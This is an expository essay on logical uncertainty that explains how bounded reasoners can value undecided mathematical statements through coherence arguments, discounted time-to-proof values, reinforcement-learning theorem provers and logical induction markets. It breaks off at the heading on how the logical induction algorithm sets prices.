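# Logical uncertainty and discounted reward: putting values on mathematical statements that are not yet decided

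## Acting on mathematics that has not been worked out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person who has a program's full code but has not run it can be unsure of the output, even though the code determines it. Mathematicians have the same kind of uncertainty when they call an unproved conjecture likely. Philosophers of probability have discussed the problem since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers studying artificial agents took it up later, because any bounded reasoner (one with limited computing time) must act before it has worked out everything it could.

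The forum post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* describes a robot that has ten seconds to pick a digit and gets a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends in that digit. Suppose the robot's program needs more than ten seconds to find this prime. The robot gets nothing if it doesn't answer, so it should guess. It can quickly discard most digits, since a prime above 5 that ended in 5 or in an even digit would be divisible by 5 or by 2. That leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9. The robot has no reason to prefer any of them, even though three of the four are as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5, because it has not found out which three.

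People reason this way too. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most of us would give each digit a one in ten chance of being the 10^100th decimal digit of π, though nothing about that digit is random. A mathematician who has not yet tried any divisors can say that a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly one in 230 for a number near 10^100. Noticing that N is odd doubles the probability to about one in 115, and this takes only a moment's thought and no new observation of the world.

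### Why probability theory cannot advise the robot

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which Yuan states as three rules for statements in a formal language. A trivially true statement, written ⊤, has probability 1. Equivalent statements have equal probability. For any statements φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Now take any statement φ that follows from the axioms the reasoner accepts.

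1. Given the axioms, φ is equivalent to ⊤.
2. Equivalent statements have equal probability, so P(φ) = P(⊤).
3. P(⊤) = 1, so P(φ) = 1.

Substituting ⊤ for φ in the third rule gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1, so any statement the axioms refute has probability 0. The derivation doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so a theorem with a trillion-line proof must have probability 1 from the start, just like one with a two-line proof. The robot must therefore give probability 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine, which it can do only if it already knows the answer. This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

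The usual defence of coherence is an argument about betting, and it has the same problem. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) presents it as a game devised by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A bookie announces a price p for an uncertain quantity X. A gambler then chooses a stake α, positive or negative, and the bookie receives α(X − p). The bookie's prices are incoherent if the gambler can choose a combination of stakes that wins in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are all expectations under a single probability distribution.

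Let X be the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2 in every possible state of the world. A bookie who doesn't know the digit might set a price of 4.5, the average of the ten digits, and would lose 2.5 for each unit staked. Any price except 2 is incoherent. But a gambler who doesn't know the digit either could not tell whether to make the stake α positive or negative, so only someone who has calculated the digit can be sure of the bookie's loss.

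In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage complained about this feature, which his own theory of rational choice shares. In a passage that Seidenfeld and his co-authors quote, he observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, which would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". Savage suspected that a theory that took this cost into account would lead to paradox, but said he could not demonstrate it.

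Assuming that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs does no harm for some imagined agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a video-game player who can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button presses. An agent that is part of the world it acts on is smaller than that world and cannot store a complete model of it. The paper lists logical uncertainty among the open problems for such agents.

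### Different ways of being unsettled

Whether a statement has a proof depends on the axioms, so we fix a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). We also fix a program, called the prover, that lists the theory's theorems day by day. A mathematical statement can relate to the prover in several ways.

| Statement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | The prover has so far listed neither the statement nor its negation | "The trillionth prime ends in 7", when the robot's ten seconds run out |
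| Resolvable | A known procedure is sure to settle it, however slowly | "The 10^100th decimal digit of π is even" |
| Verifiable (Σ1) | If it is true, some finite computation will confirm it | "Somewhere in the decimals of π there are a thousand sevens in a row" |
| Falsifiable (Π1) | If it is false, some finite computation will refute it | "Nowhere in the decimals of π are there a thousand sevens in a row" |
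| Independent | The theory can never prove or refute it | "Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction", for a prover that works in Peano arithmetic |

A mathematical statement that is undecided now may be decided later. The Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces, had no proof for almost a century, though many mathematicians had come to believe it. Grigori Perelman proved it in papers from 2002 and 2003.

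The labels also overlap. A resolvable statement is both verifiable and falsifiable, since the procedure will deliver a yes or a no. A search through the digits of π for a thousand sevens in a row can only end in a yes. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is falsifiable, because a contradiction would show up in some finite derivation, yet Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. It cannot refute its consistency either, if it proves only truths. To someone searching for a proof, an independent statement looks like one whose proof is long, and there is no general method for telling the two apart.

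A coherent reasoner can be uncertain about independent statements, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove. A theorem that Yuan believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman makes this exact. Coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom and theorem of a theory correspond to random choices among the theory's models, the structures in which its axioms hold. The models agree on what is provable and differ only on what is independent. So a coherent reasoner can start with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, later come to believe that they are consistent, which the axioms themselves don't settle, and update on that. It can't have any doubt about a digit of π, however tedious the digit is to compute, because the axioms already determine it.

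### Prices, expectations and delay

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the robot gives each of the four possible last digits a probability of 1/4, guessing any one of them has an expected value of a quarter of a cookie, and answering 2 has an expected value of zero. The robot values cookies and is unsure only about which answer leads to one, so it doesn't need to imagine what the world would be like if the trillionth prime ended in some other digit, which may not even make sense.

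Pricing a bet means naming the amount at which one would be equally willing to buy or sell it. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the prime ends in 7. At a price of 1/4, the buyer gains 3/4 if it does and loses 1/4 otherwise, so if the probability is 1/4, the average gain is zero. This is why philosophers often read prices as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) applies this idea to unproven mathematical statements, using a model of fair bets that combines probability with the theory of algorithms.

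A bet on a mathematical statement can't pay out until somebody has settled the statement, which could take an afternoon or a century. Economists account for delay by choosing a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and valuing a reward of 1 that arrives t days from now at γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten days away is worth about 0.90 today, one a hundred days away about 0.37, and one a thousand days away about 0.00004. γ can represent either impatience or risk. If there is a one per cent chance each day that the game ends for good, then 0.99^t is the chance that the reward is still there on day t. The robot's deadline is a cruder form of discounting, in which a cookie keeps its full value for ten seconds and then has none.

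If the date of a reward is uncertain, its value is the average of the discounted reward over the possible dates, not the reward discounted to the average date. Suppose a payment is certain to come, with even chances of coming in ten days or in a thousand. It is worth about 0.45, while a payment on the average date, 505 days from now, would be worth less than 0.01.

Discounting also makes a ticket's price differ from the credence in its statement. A ticket on a statement with credence 0.9 that pays in a hundred days is worth about 0.33, while one on a statement with credence 0.4 that pays tomorrow is worth about 0.40. Pricing the less likely statement higher is not irrational, but anyone who reads prices as degrees of belief has to correct for the delay.

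### Earlier replies

Philosophers tried to relax the assumption of logical omniscience long before anyone built agents that required this. The statistician I. J. Good treated coherence as a goal for the end of inquiry. On his view, which he called evolving or dynamic probability, a reasoner who discovers that hypothesis h entails evidence e raises the probability of e given h to 1 and repairs its other beliefs as well as it can. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber objected that this allows almost any repair. If h had probability 0.5 and the conjunction of h and e had probability 0.3, the two must now be equal. The reasoner can lower the probability of h to 0.3, raise that of the conjunction to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6, so the discovery can count against h, leave its probability unchanged, or count in its favor.

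Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to tie coherence to what the individual actually knows of logic. If the robot cannot yet rule out 1, 3, 7 or 9, all four are possibilities for it, and a price of 1/4 on each is not a mistake. Garber objected that this proposal provides little of the mathematical structure that made probability theory attractive. Seidenfeld and his colleagues ask what difference remains between coherent and incoherent prices once the agent may draw up its own list of possibilities.

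Garber's own solution keeps the laws of probability but uses a smaller language. He thought it absurd that it should be irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003), when it isn't irrational not to know how many books are in the Library of Congress. His other reason came from the history of science. Einstein's confidence in his theory of gravity rose in 1915 when he found that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He had learned that his equations entailed the anomaly, something a logically omniscient physicist would already have known.

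Garber therefore restricts the reasoner to the few sentences that matter for the problem at hand and treats "h entails e" as one of them, with no internal structure. Coherence then requires certainty only about truth-functional tautologies in this small language, such as "A or not A". To make sentences of the form "A entails B" behave somewhat like entailment, Garber adds the condition that P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B"). Anyone who is certain of both A and "A entails B" must then be certain of B. He proved that coherent probabilities can meet this condition and still give every such entailment a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

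The robot in *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* works similarly. It starts by treating all combinations of truth values as equally likely, then eliminates combinations as it proves theorems. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true, but the robot doesn't know this yet. At first it gives A a probability of 1/2. Proving that at least one of the three is true raises this to 4/7. Proofs that A excludes B and that A excludes C lower it to 2/5 and then 1/4. Proving that B excludes C then raises it to 1/3, although that theorem doesn't involve A. If A is the true statement, correct theorems have temporarily made the robot's belief in it less accurate. The computation also grows quickly, because the ten possible last digits already give 1,024 combinations and each further sentence doubles the number.

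Gaifman similarly restricted the rules of inference in 2004, so that logically equivalent sentences no longer automatically share a probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues raise two objections to such proposals. First, a person's actual ignorance need not match the limits of any weakened logic, since someone may miss a simple tautology and know a hard theorem. Second, Hacking, Garber and Gaifman supply no decision theory, so it remains unclear how an agent should act on the modified probabilities. The second objection seems to me more damaging for anyone who started from the robot's problem.

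 For the robot, a set of permitted credences is of little use without a rule for acting on them.

Their own proposal treats some incoherent prices as worse than others. Rounding a coherent distribution to ten decimal places can make it incoherent, but this is a much smaller fault than the incoherence that can come from rounding to two. They measure the fault by dividing the gambler's guaranteed gain by the size of the bets, since doubling the stakes doubles the gain without making the prices any worse. On one version of this measure, a single price p for a quantity whose true value is c has a degree of incoherence of |c − p|. The price of 4.5 for the sixth digit of π therefore has a degree of 2.5. A price of 1/4 on the right last digit of the robot's prime has a degree of 3/4, and the same price on a wrong digit has a degree of 1/4.

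An incoherent reasoner can still learn. Seidenfeld and his co-authors consider a circle with a square inscribed in it. A random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π, so throwing random points is a slow way to find the digits of π. For cases like this, Good imagined an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who throws the points but doesn't tell the statistician that the square is inscribed. The statistician can then treat the frequency as an ordinary unknown and stay coherent. After 10^16 throws, she would be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the probability lies in a range that makes the sixth digit of π a 2. But someone has to know enough to design this arrangement. Using degrees of incoherence makes it unnecessary. Under fairly mild conditions, a reasoner who starts with incoherent credences about 2/π and applies Bayes' rule to the throws will almost surely converge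 on the true value, and its degree of incoherence will fall to zero.

That result depends on a supply of repeated random trials with known links to the answer, which a single conjecture rarely has. The measure is also hard to use in advance, because computing |c − p| requires the value c, which the reasoner doesn't have. Later work on logical induction instead changes the betting test so that only opponents with limited computing power count. But the robot at its deadline needs to know something more basic than how to test its prices, namely what number, if any, should guide its action on a statement that the prover has not yet decided, and what would make that number useful.

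## The proposal: value a statement by the discounted reward it will bring

One candidate for this number is the reward the robot can expect from the statement, with later rewards counting for less. Take a claim that pays 1 on the day the prover proves φ, and nothing if that day never comes. Let τ be the number of days until then, with τ = ∞ if the prover never proves φ. With a discount factor of γ, the claim is worth γ^τ today. A reasoner who doesn't know τ can average over the possible days, which gives the discounted value of φ:

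V(φ) = E[γ^τ] = P(τ = 0) + γP(τ = 1) + γ²P(τ = 2) + …

Here E is the expected value, and γ^∞ counts as 0. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reasoner sees a 30 per cent chance of a proof in 10 days, a 30 per cent chance of a proof in 100 days and a 40 per cent chance that no proof ever comes. Then V(φ) is 0.3 × 0.904 + 0.3 × 0.366 + 0, or about 0.38.

Every statement in the theory's language has a value between 0 and 1. For an independent statement, γ^τ is 0 because no proof is ever found. A reasoner who doesn't know that the statement is independent may still give it a positive value, just as a losing lottery ticket has a price before the draw.

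Ordinary bets on truth can't cover all these cases, because a bet has no defined outcome if there is neither a proof nor a refutation. MacFie therefore restricts the model of fair bets to problems that some program is sure to answer. One example of the difficulty comes from Gödel, who considered the proposition that for each n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of π. Gödel thought that its probability converges to 1 as one verifies it for larger n, and the philosopher George Boolos asked for which n it would exceed 0.999. But a bet on the proposition might never be settled, since there may be no proof or refutation. A claim on a proof still has a defined value in that case, because it pays nothing. The drawback is that someone can be almost sure of Gödel's proposition and still value the claim at nearly 0, because they see no way to prove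 it.

The proposal also deals with the theorem that has a trillion-line proof, to which a coherent reasoner must give probability 1 from the start. If the prover needs ten thousand days to reach that proof, the claim is worth 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44, so a reasoner can ignore the theorem without misjudging its worth.

The proposal moves the uncertainty from the truth of φ to the running time of one program, the prover. The uncertainty is still logical. The prover is a fixed program, so its code determines τ as completely as the definition of π determines a digit, and a logically omniscient reasoner would already know τ. The move is progress, though, because a reasoner can learn from the record of past running times.

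No single text seems to set out the whole proposal, so one has to assemble it from work on training theorem provers, comparing algorithms, checking hardware designs and designing betting markets. The people who did this work did not offer E[γ^τ] as a theory of logical uncertainty.

### How the value changes during a search

Suppose the prover has not proved φ yet. Let q be the chance that it does so tomorrow, and let V′ be what the claim will be worth tomorrow if it doesn't. Then

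V(φ) = γ(q + (1 − q)V′).

If q is the same every day, V′ equals V, and solving the equation gives V = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)). With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is about 0.50. The prover is certain to prove such a statement eventually, but discounting for the wait roughly halves its value.

*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein, 1995) showed how a reasoner could get such chances from experience. The paper's prover tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by looking for a counterexample, an assignment of true and false to the basic sentences that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The conclusion follows if there is no counterexample, so a long search that finds none is evidence that the conclusion follows, even before the search is complete.

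They ran the prover on 750 randomly generated problems. The conclusion followed in 30 per cent of them. Where it didn't follow, the chance of searching 40 per cent of the space without finding a counterexample was 0.2. If a new problem reaches that point with no counterexample, Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68. When they used a simple heuristic to reorder the parts of each problem before searching, counterexamples turned up sooner, so the same amount of searching without finding one raised the probability to 0.84.

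To turn these figures into discounted values, suppose the full search takes a hundred days. If the conclusion follows, it is proved only on the last day, so at the start the claim is worth 0.3 × 0.99^100, or about 0.11. After forty days without a counterexample it is worth 0.68 × 0.99^60, or about 0.37. The value has more than tripled because the claim is now more probable and the reward is nearer.

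Horvitz and Klein keep credibility and delay apart. Their reasoner assigns a probability to the conclusion being true and a utility to each action after each possible delay. It keeps searching while the expected gain from a better-informed decision exceeds the loss from acting later. The gain minus the loss is called the net expected value of computation. Their arrangement is better than a single discounted value for a choice such as fight or flight, because the outcome depends on whether the formula is true and how soon one acts, and the formula may be true long before anyone proves it. V(φ) fits cases where the reward comes with the proof itself.

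### Theorem provers that learn discounted values

The closest published match to V(φ) is a scoring rule for a theorem prover. *Automated Theorem Proving in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusumoto, Yahata and Sakai, 2018) trains a program by rewarding it for proving formulas built from "and", "or", "implies" and "not". The program starts from the formula it has to prove and applies one rule of inference at a time until nothing remains to prove. It receives a reward of 1 at that point and 0 at every earlier step, so a proof that takes n steps has a discounted return of γ^n. A failed attempt counts as n = ∞. The paper uses γ = 0.95 because, of the several values tried, it led to the most proofs in the training library.

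If two formulas both need a proof, the program has to prove one and then the other, so the step counts add and the values multiply. For example, formulas with values of 0.95^10 and 0.95^20 have a combined value of 0.95^30. Kusumoto and colleagues therefore calculated the value of a list of unfinished goals by multiplying the values of the individual goals.

Once the program has a fixed way of choosing its next step, nothing in the set-up is random, so each formula has one definite return that anyone could find by running the program. But there are infinitely many formulas, so a trained neural network estimates the return from the formula's structure. Much like the robot with its prime number, the network has to estimate the result of a computation that nobody has run.

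The estimates were fairly accurate. On formulas kept out of training, the best network had a mean squared error of 0.036, against 0.142 for one that only counted which symbols occurred. A prover guided by these values solved 84 per cent of the theorems in a separate test library within ten seconds each, while a standard automatic tactic in the proof assistant Coq solved 52 per cent. The share of training theorems that the program proved rose from 41 to 86 per cent over four rounds when it had millions of extra examples derived from the library, but fell to 14 per cent without them.

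This is good evidence that a reasoner can learn discounted proof values and act on them, but the setting is easy. A known procedure can decide every formula in this logic, so no statement stays open forever. The exponent counts the steps in one program's proof rather than days, and a provable formula scores 0 if the program fails to prove it. The test formulas also came from the same kind of random generator as the training formulas. A famous conjecture, by contrast, has few similar statements with known proof dates.

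A second prover, described in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), uses almost the same score. Each stage of a successful search receives 0.99^d, where d is the number of inferences left to complete the proof, and each stage of an unsuccessful search receives 0. The 0.99 again came from trying several values.

More recent systems often don't discount rewards. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, as losing 1 point for each step, so shorter proofs still score higher even though γ is typically set to 1. The lectures justify leaving out the discount because each attempt has a limited length. Without that limit, a statement with no proof would score minus infinity, and one would have to choose a cut-off before comparing it with anything else. Discounting keeps the value finite without a cut-off.

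*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) does not discount for time. It defines the value of a partly written proof as the probability that it will end in a valid one. In its idealized model, this value rises with each correct step and falls to 0 permanently at the first error. As γ approaches 1, γ^τ approaches 1 for every finite τ and stays at 0 if the prover never finds a proof, so V(φ) approaches a similar quantity, the probability that the prover will ever prove φ.

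### A clock that may stop

The discount can also stand for risk, as in the game with a constant daily chance of ending. Suppose the prover works against a clock that keeps running each day with probability γ, whatever has happened before. If the proof of φ would come on day τ, the clock lasts that long with probability γ^τ, and averaging over τ gives V(φ) again. So V(φ) is the probability that the prover proves φ before the clock stops. A statement with a one per cent chance of a proof each day has a value of about 0.50 because the clock also has a one per cent chance of stopping each day, so either is almost equally likely to happen first.

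The formula holds only if the clock is independent of the proof date. That condition fails if a funder tends to cancel projects when a proof looks far off, because slow proofs then face a higher risk of cancellation than γ represents.

Mansour (1999), in *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function*, gives a short proof of the general equivalence. If a process stops after a random number of steps N, the reward at step t counts only if N is at least t. When the chance of stopping is the same at every step, the probability that N is at least t equals the factor by which discounting would multiply that reward. Mansour also describes the clock as a "black hole", an extra state that the process can enter from any other state and after which every reward is 0.

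Having only one clock matters. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) notes that adding up costs under several discount factors describes a process with partial information and not, in general, one with several time scales. Suppose a reasoner thinks its clock is equally likely to have a daily survival chance of 0.9 or 0.99. A clock with the 0.9 chance would almost certainly have stopped within fifty days, so if the clock is still running then, the reasoner should be more than 99 per cent sure that the chance is 0.99. The reasoner therefore becomes more patient with time, which no fixed γ can represent.

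A theory for comparing algorithms gives V(φ) an exact meaning as a preference. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) begins with two algorithms and a hundred problems. Algorithm A solves 99 of them in a second each, then runs for ten days on the last without solving it. Algorithm B runs for ten days on every problem and solves none. Almost anyone would prefer A, but B could have the lower average running time, since A might need a century for its last problem. If both have a bug that keeps their long runs from ever ending, both averages are infinite and can't be used to rank the algorithms.

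Graham and colleagues start from six conditions on preferences. Four closely resemble the standard conditions behind expected utility. The fifth is that a sure finish at time t is at least as good as any run that takes t or longer, and the sixth is that finishing before the time limit is strictly better than not finishing. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks algorithms by expected utility. The utility of finishing at time t is the probability p at which a sure finish at t is exactly as good as a gamble that gives an immediate answer with probability p and otherwise never gives one. If a claim on φ has a value of 0.38, the reasoner would exchange it for a 38 per cent chance of being paid at once.

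The same theory derives the discount from an unknown time limit. If all that matters is finishing in time, the utility of finishing at time t is the probability that the limit is later than t. When only the average limit, κ, is known, Graham and colleagues recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond that average. The utility is then e^(−t/κ). An average limit of 100 days gives a daily discount factor of e^(−0.01), or about 0.99.

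Different knowledge about the time limit leads to a different utility curve. If one knows only that the limit falls before a fixed date, the utility declines in a straight line to 0 on that date. If one knows only the limit's order of magnitude, the utility falls as a power of t, which is much slower in the long run than an exponential. Graham and colleagues tuned a program for logic puzzles to one such curve and then scored it by another. In the worst case, this mismatch lost 37 per cent of the utility the program could have had.

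Rationality alone doesn't require exponential discounting. The seven axioms in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allow the discount factor to vary with the situation and the action, and sometimes to exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A fixed discount factor γ is therefore an assumption about how time is measured or about the reasoner's preferences, and the proposal needs a reason for it in each application.

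### Programs that play against each other

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, has used a clock of this kind in a game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and must have an answer ready at every moment. At each step, the run ends with a small fixed probability ε. The programs' answers at that point become their moves in an ordinary game, which determines the players' payoffs. Each program faces logical uncertainty about the other because it has the full code but may not have time to compute what that code will do.

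Kosoy observes that this looks much like a game repeated over many rounds with discounted payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated version, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Kosoy describes a similar program that sets its answer to "cooperate", begins to simulate the other program, and copies the simulated program's answers once it produces them. According to Kosoy, two such programs form a Nash equilibrium if ε is small enough, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

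Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the simulation needs ten steps to reveal the opponent's answer. Two copies of Kosoy's program cooperate and get 3 each. Against Kosoy's program, a program that always defects gets 5 if the run ends within the first ten steps (probability about 0.10) and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is about 1.4, less than the 3 that a copy of Kosoy's program would get.

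The argument works only if the simulation stays close behind the program it imitates. If simulating each step takes two steps, the delay grows as the run goes on. A program that cooperates until late in the run and then defects would probably be well ahead of its imitator when the run ends, and could gain from that lead however small ε is.

Kosoy's game and her Turing reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses which programs to run, both assign values to decisions rather than statements. The game also has no prover. But it shows that discounting can come from the limits on thinking itself, even when no one in the game is impatient. An insight that needs t more steps has only a (1 − ε)^t chance of arriving in time to affect the outcome.

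### Payment by the day

A claim can also pay in small instalments. Let it pay 1 − γ on the day of the proof and on every day after that. Its value today is

(1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + γ^(τ+2) + …) = γ^τ,

because the series in the second bracket adds up to γ^τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the holder gets 0.01 a day for ever instead of 1 at once, and should be indifferent between the two.

Instalments suggest a natural claim on falsifiable statements as well, such as the one that the decimals of π nowhere contain a thousand sevens in a row. Let the claim pay 1 − γ a day, starting today, until a refutation arrives on day ρ, with ρ = ∞ if none ever does. Its value is

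(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(ρ−1)) = 1 − γ^ρ.

With γ = 0.99, a statement that meets its refutation on day 100 is worth 0.63, and one that never does is worth 1.

Both formulas also appear in work on checking hardware and software, where they measure a system's quality rather than a reward. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) extends LTL, a logic that engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. In standard LTL, "every request eventually gets a response" is either true or false, however long the wait. The extended version gives such sentences degrees of satisfaction. With exponential discounting, "eventually p" has the value γ^t if p first holds at step t, and "always p" has the value 1 − γ^t if p first fails at step t.

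The choice of claim matters most for independent statements, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic for a prover working in that theory. A claim that pays when a proof is found is worth 0, while one that pays until a refutation is found is worth 1. Almagor and colleagues also consider discounting towards other numbers, such as 1/2 for someone who is ambivalent about the distant future. V(φ) therefore gives an independent statement the value 0 because of the terms of the claim, and this value is not evidence that the statement is false.

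Betting markets can offer undiscounted versions of both claims. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) uses the example of Bob's death. "Bob will die" is verifiable, and an asset on it pays $1 if he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, and an asset on it pays $1 immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. Traders would call the first a long position on Bob's death and the second a short one. Each price reflects the probability of the statement, with no deduction for waiting.

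The holder of the second asset gets 1 today and gives back 1 on day ρ, so its discounted value is 1 − γ^ρ, the same as that of the daily payments. The daily version is more practical because its holder never has to return anything, while someone who got a dollar in advance may have spent it by the time the refutation arrives. But it works only with a discount, because at γ = 1 the daily payment of 1 − γ is zero.

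Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also warn that markets on questions with no fixed end often predict whether someone will prove a sentence, not whether it is true. V(φ) is designed to do this. Their remedy, a game between a verifier and a falsifier, is meant for statements that no single observation can settle. Another drawback of discounting is that V(φ) and V(not φ) need not add up to 1, so they can't in general be probabilities. A claim that pays 1 when φ is refuted, together with the daily payments until then, is still always worth exactly 1.

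### Why a finite search is enough

A finite search can't in general show that φ has no proof, but it can determine γ^τ to within 0.01 in a fixed time. With γ = 0.99, a payment on day 458 is worth 0.01002 today and one on day 459 is worth 0.00992, so it is enough to run the prover from day 0 through day 458, 459 days in all.

1. If it proves φ on one of these days, τ is known and γ^τ can be calculated exactly.
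2. If it doesn't, any proof must come on day 459 or later, so γ^τ lies between 0 and 0.00992.

For any other margin of error δ, the search has to cover n days, where γ^n is at most δ, so n must be at least ln δ / ln γ. The length of the search doesn't depend on φ, however hard φ is to decide.

Almagor and colleagues rely on the same fact when they check whether a system reaches a required level of quality. A discounted value that falls below that level does so within a bounded number of steps. Otherwise, they can replace the discounted condition with an ordinary true-or-false one. Similarly, *Discounting the future in systems theory* reports that the discounted properties of a wide class of systems can be computed to any desired precision, and that small changes to a system change these properties only slightly.

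The fact also helps someone who wants to learn typical values from past cases. Graham and colleagues prove that one can estimate an algorithm's expected utility from runs cut off at a fixed time, even if its average running time is infinite. If we use the utility curve with an average limit of a hundred days and want to be 95 per cent sure that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, their formula gives about 666 runs, each cut off after at most 300 days. For a prover, each run would be an attempt on a statement drawn at random from some fixed source. The result would be an average for that source and would not show how far a particular statement differs from it.

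None of this helps the robot if it has ten seconds and the prover's 459 days are real days. A finite search is useful when a computer can run through the prover's schedule much faster than the rewards arrive, or when the reasoner wants to score old statements to value new ones. The bound of 0.01 also applies only to the value as of day 0. Someone who has waited 459 days without seeing a proof can't conclude that the claim is nearly worthless, because a proof the next day would be worth 0.99 to them.

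## Market prices as degrees of belief: logical induction

With γ = 0.99, a claim on a theorem that the prover is certain to prove a year from now is worth about 0.03 today. To judge how likely the theorem is to be true, one needs a price with no deduction for the wait. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give such a price for every statement in a formal language. They treat the price of a share that is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false as the reasoner's credence in φ.

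The prices must not allow any efficient trader who takes bounded risk to make unlimited profit. A rule that produces such prices is a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for any prover. Their test is weaker than de Finetti's, which a bookie fails if a gambler who already knows the answer is sure to win. Under the new test, the gambler has to find the winning bets by a reasonably fast computation, and the bookie fails only if the winnings can grow without limit.

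### What counts as beating the market

On each day n, the reasoner lists a price for each statement, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. A program must generate these lists. Meanwhile, the prover publishes the theorems it has found so far, for example all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each statement and a column for each day. The columns separate what the reasoner has already concluded from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people know how to tell whether "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count the ones first.

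A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy every day. The strategy sets how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. A trader that sells a share receives its price now and owes 1 if the statement is true. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader needs no mathematical knowledge. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one.

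While statements are undecided, nobody can say exactly what a trader's holdings are worth, so the definition values them in many possible worlds. A world labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On day n, the definition uses only the worlds in which every theorem the prover has published so far is true. Such a world may still contain a contradiction that the prover has not yet found. Each new theorem rules out the worlds in which it is false.

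One of the paper's examples involves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A share in the conjecture costs 0.98, a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 0.90 and a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 0.05. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one in the conjecture, at a net cost of 2.47. If the prover has published "1 + 1 = 2" but has not decided the conjecture, the trade makes money whether the conjecture is true or false. In worlds where it is false, the holdings are worth 4 and the trader gains 1.53. In worlds where it is true, the trader owes 1 on the share sold, so the gain is 0.53.

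A trader exploits the market if its total gains, measured on every day and in every world not yet ruled out on that day, are bounded below but not above. For example, a trader might buy one share of "1 + 1 = 2" a day in a market that always prices it at 0.50. If the prover takes ten days to publish the statement, the trader never risks losing more than 5. After that, it has gained 0.50 on every share it holds, and its gains grow without limit as it keeps buying. Buying a share a day of an independent statement at 0.50 does not exploit the market, because the statement will always be true in some remaining worlds and false in others, so the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain.

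Traders can profit even from shares that never pay. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but decides neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 0.20 and ten in ψ at 0.30 cost 5 altogether. Once the prover publishes "φ or ψ", at least ten of the shares are worth 1 each in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least 5. In an ordinary betting market, a gain has to wait for a result.

The definition also requires traders to respond to prices continuously, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a small change in an order. Without this rule there might be no stable price. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. If traders could buy at any price below 0.50 and sell at any other, they would trade at every price. A continuous trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have some price in between at which it does neither. For a sequence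 of such self-referring statements, one for each day, the prices of a logical inductor converge on 0.50, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.50 the price will fall on.

### How the algorithm sets prices

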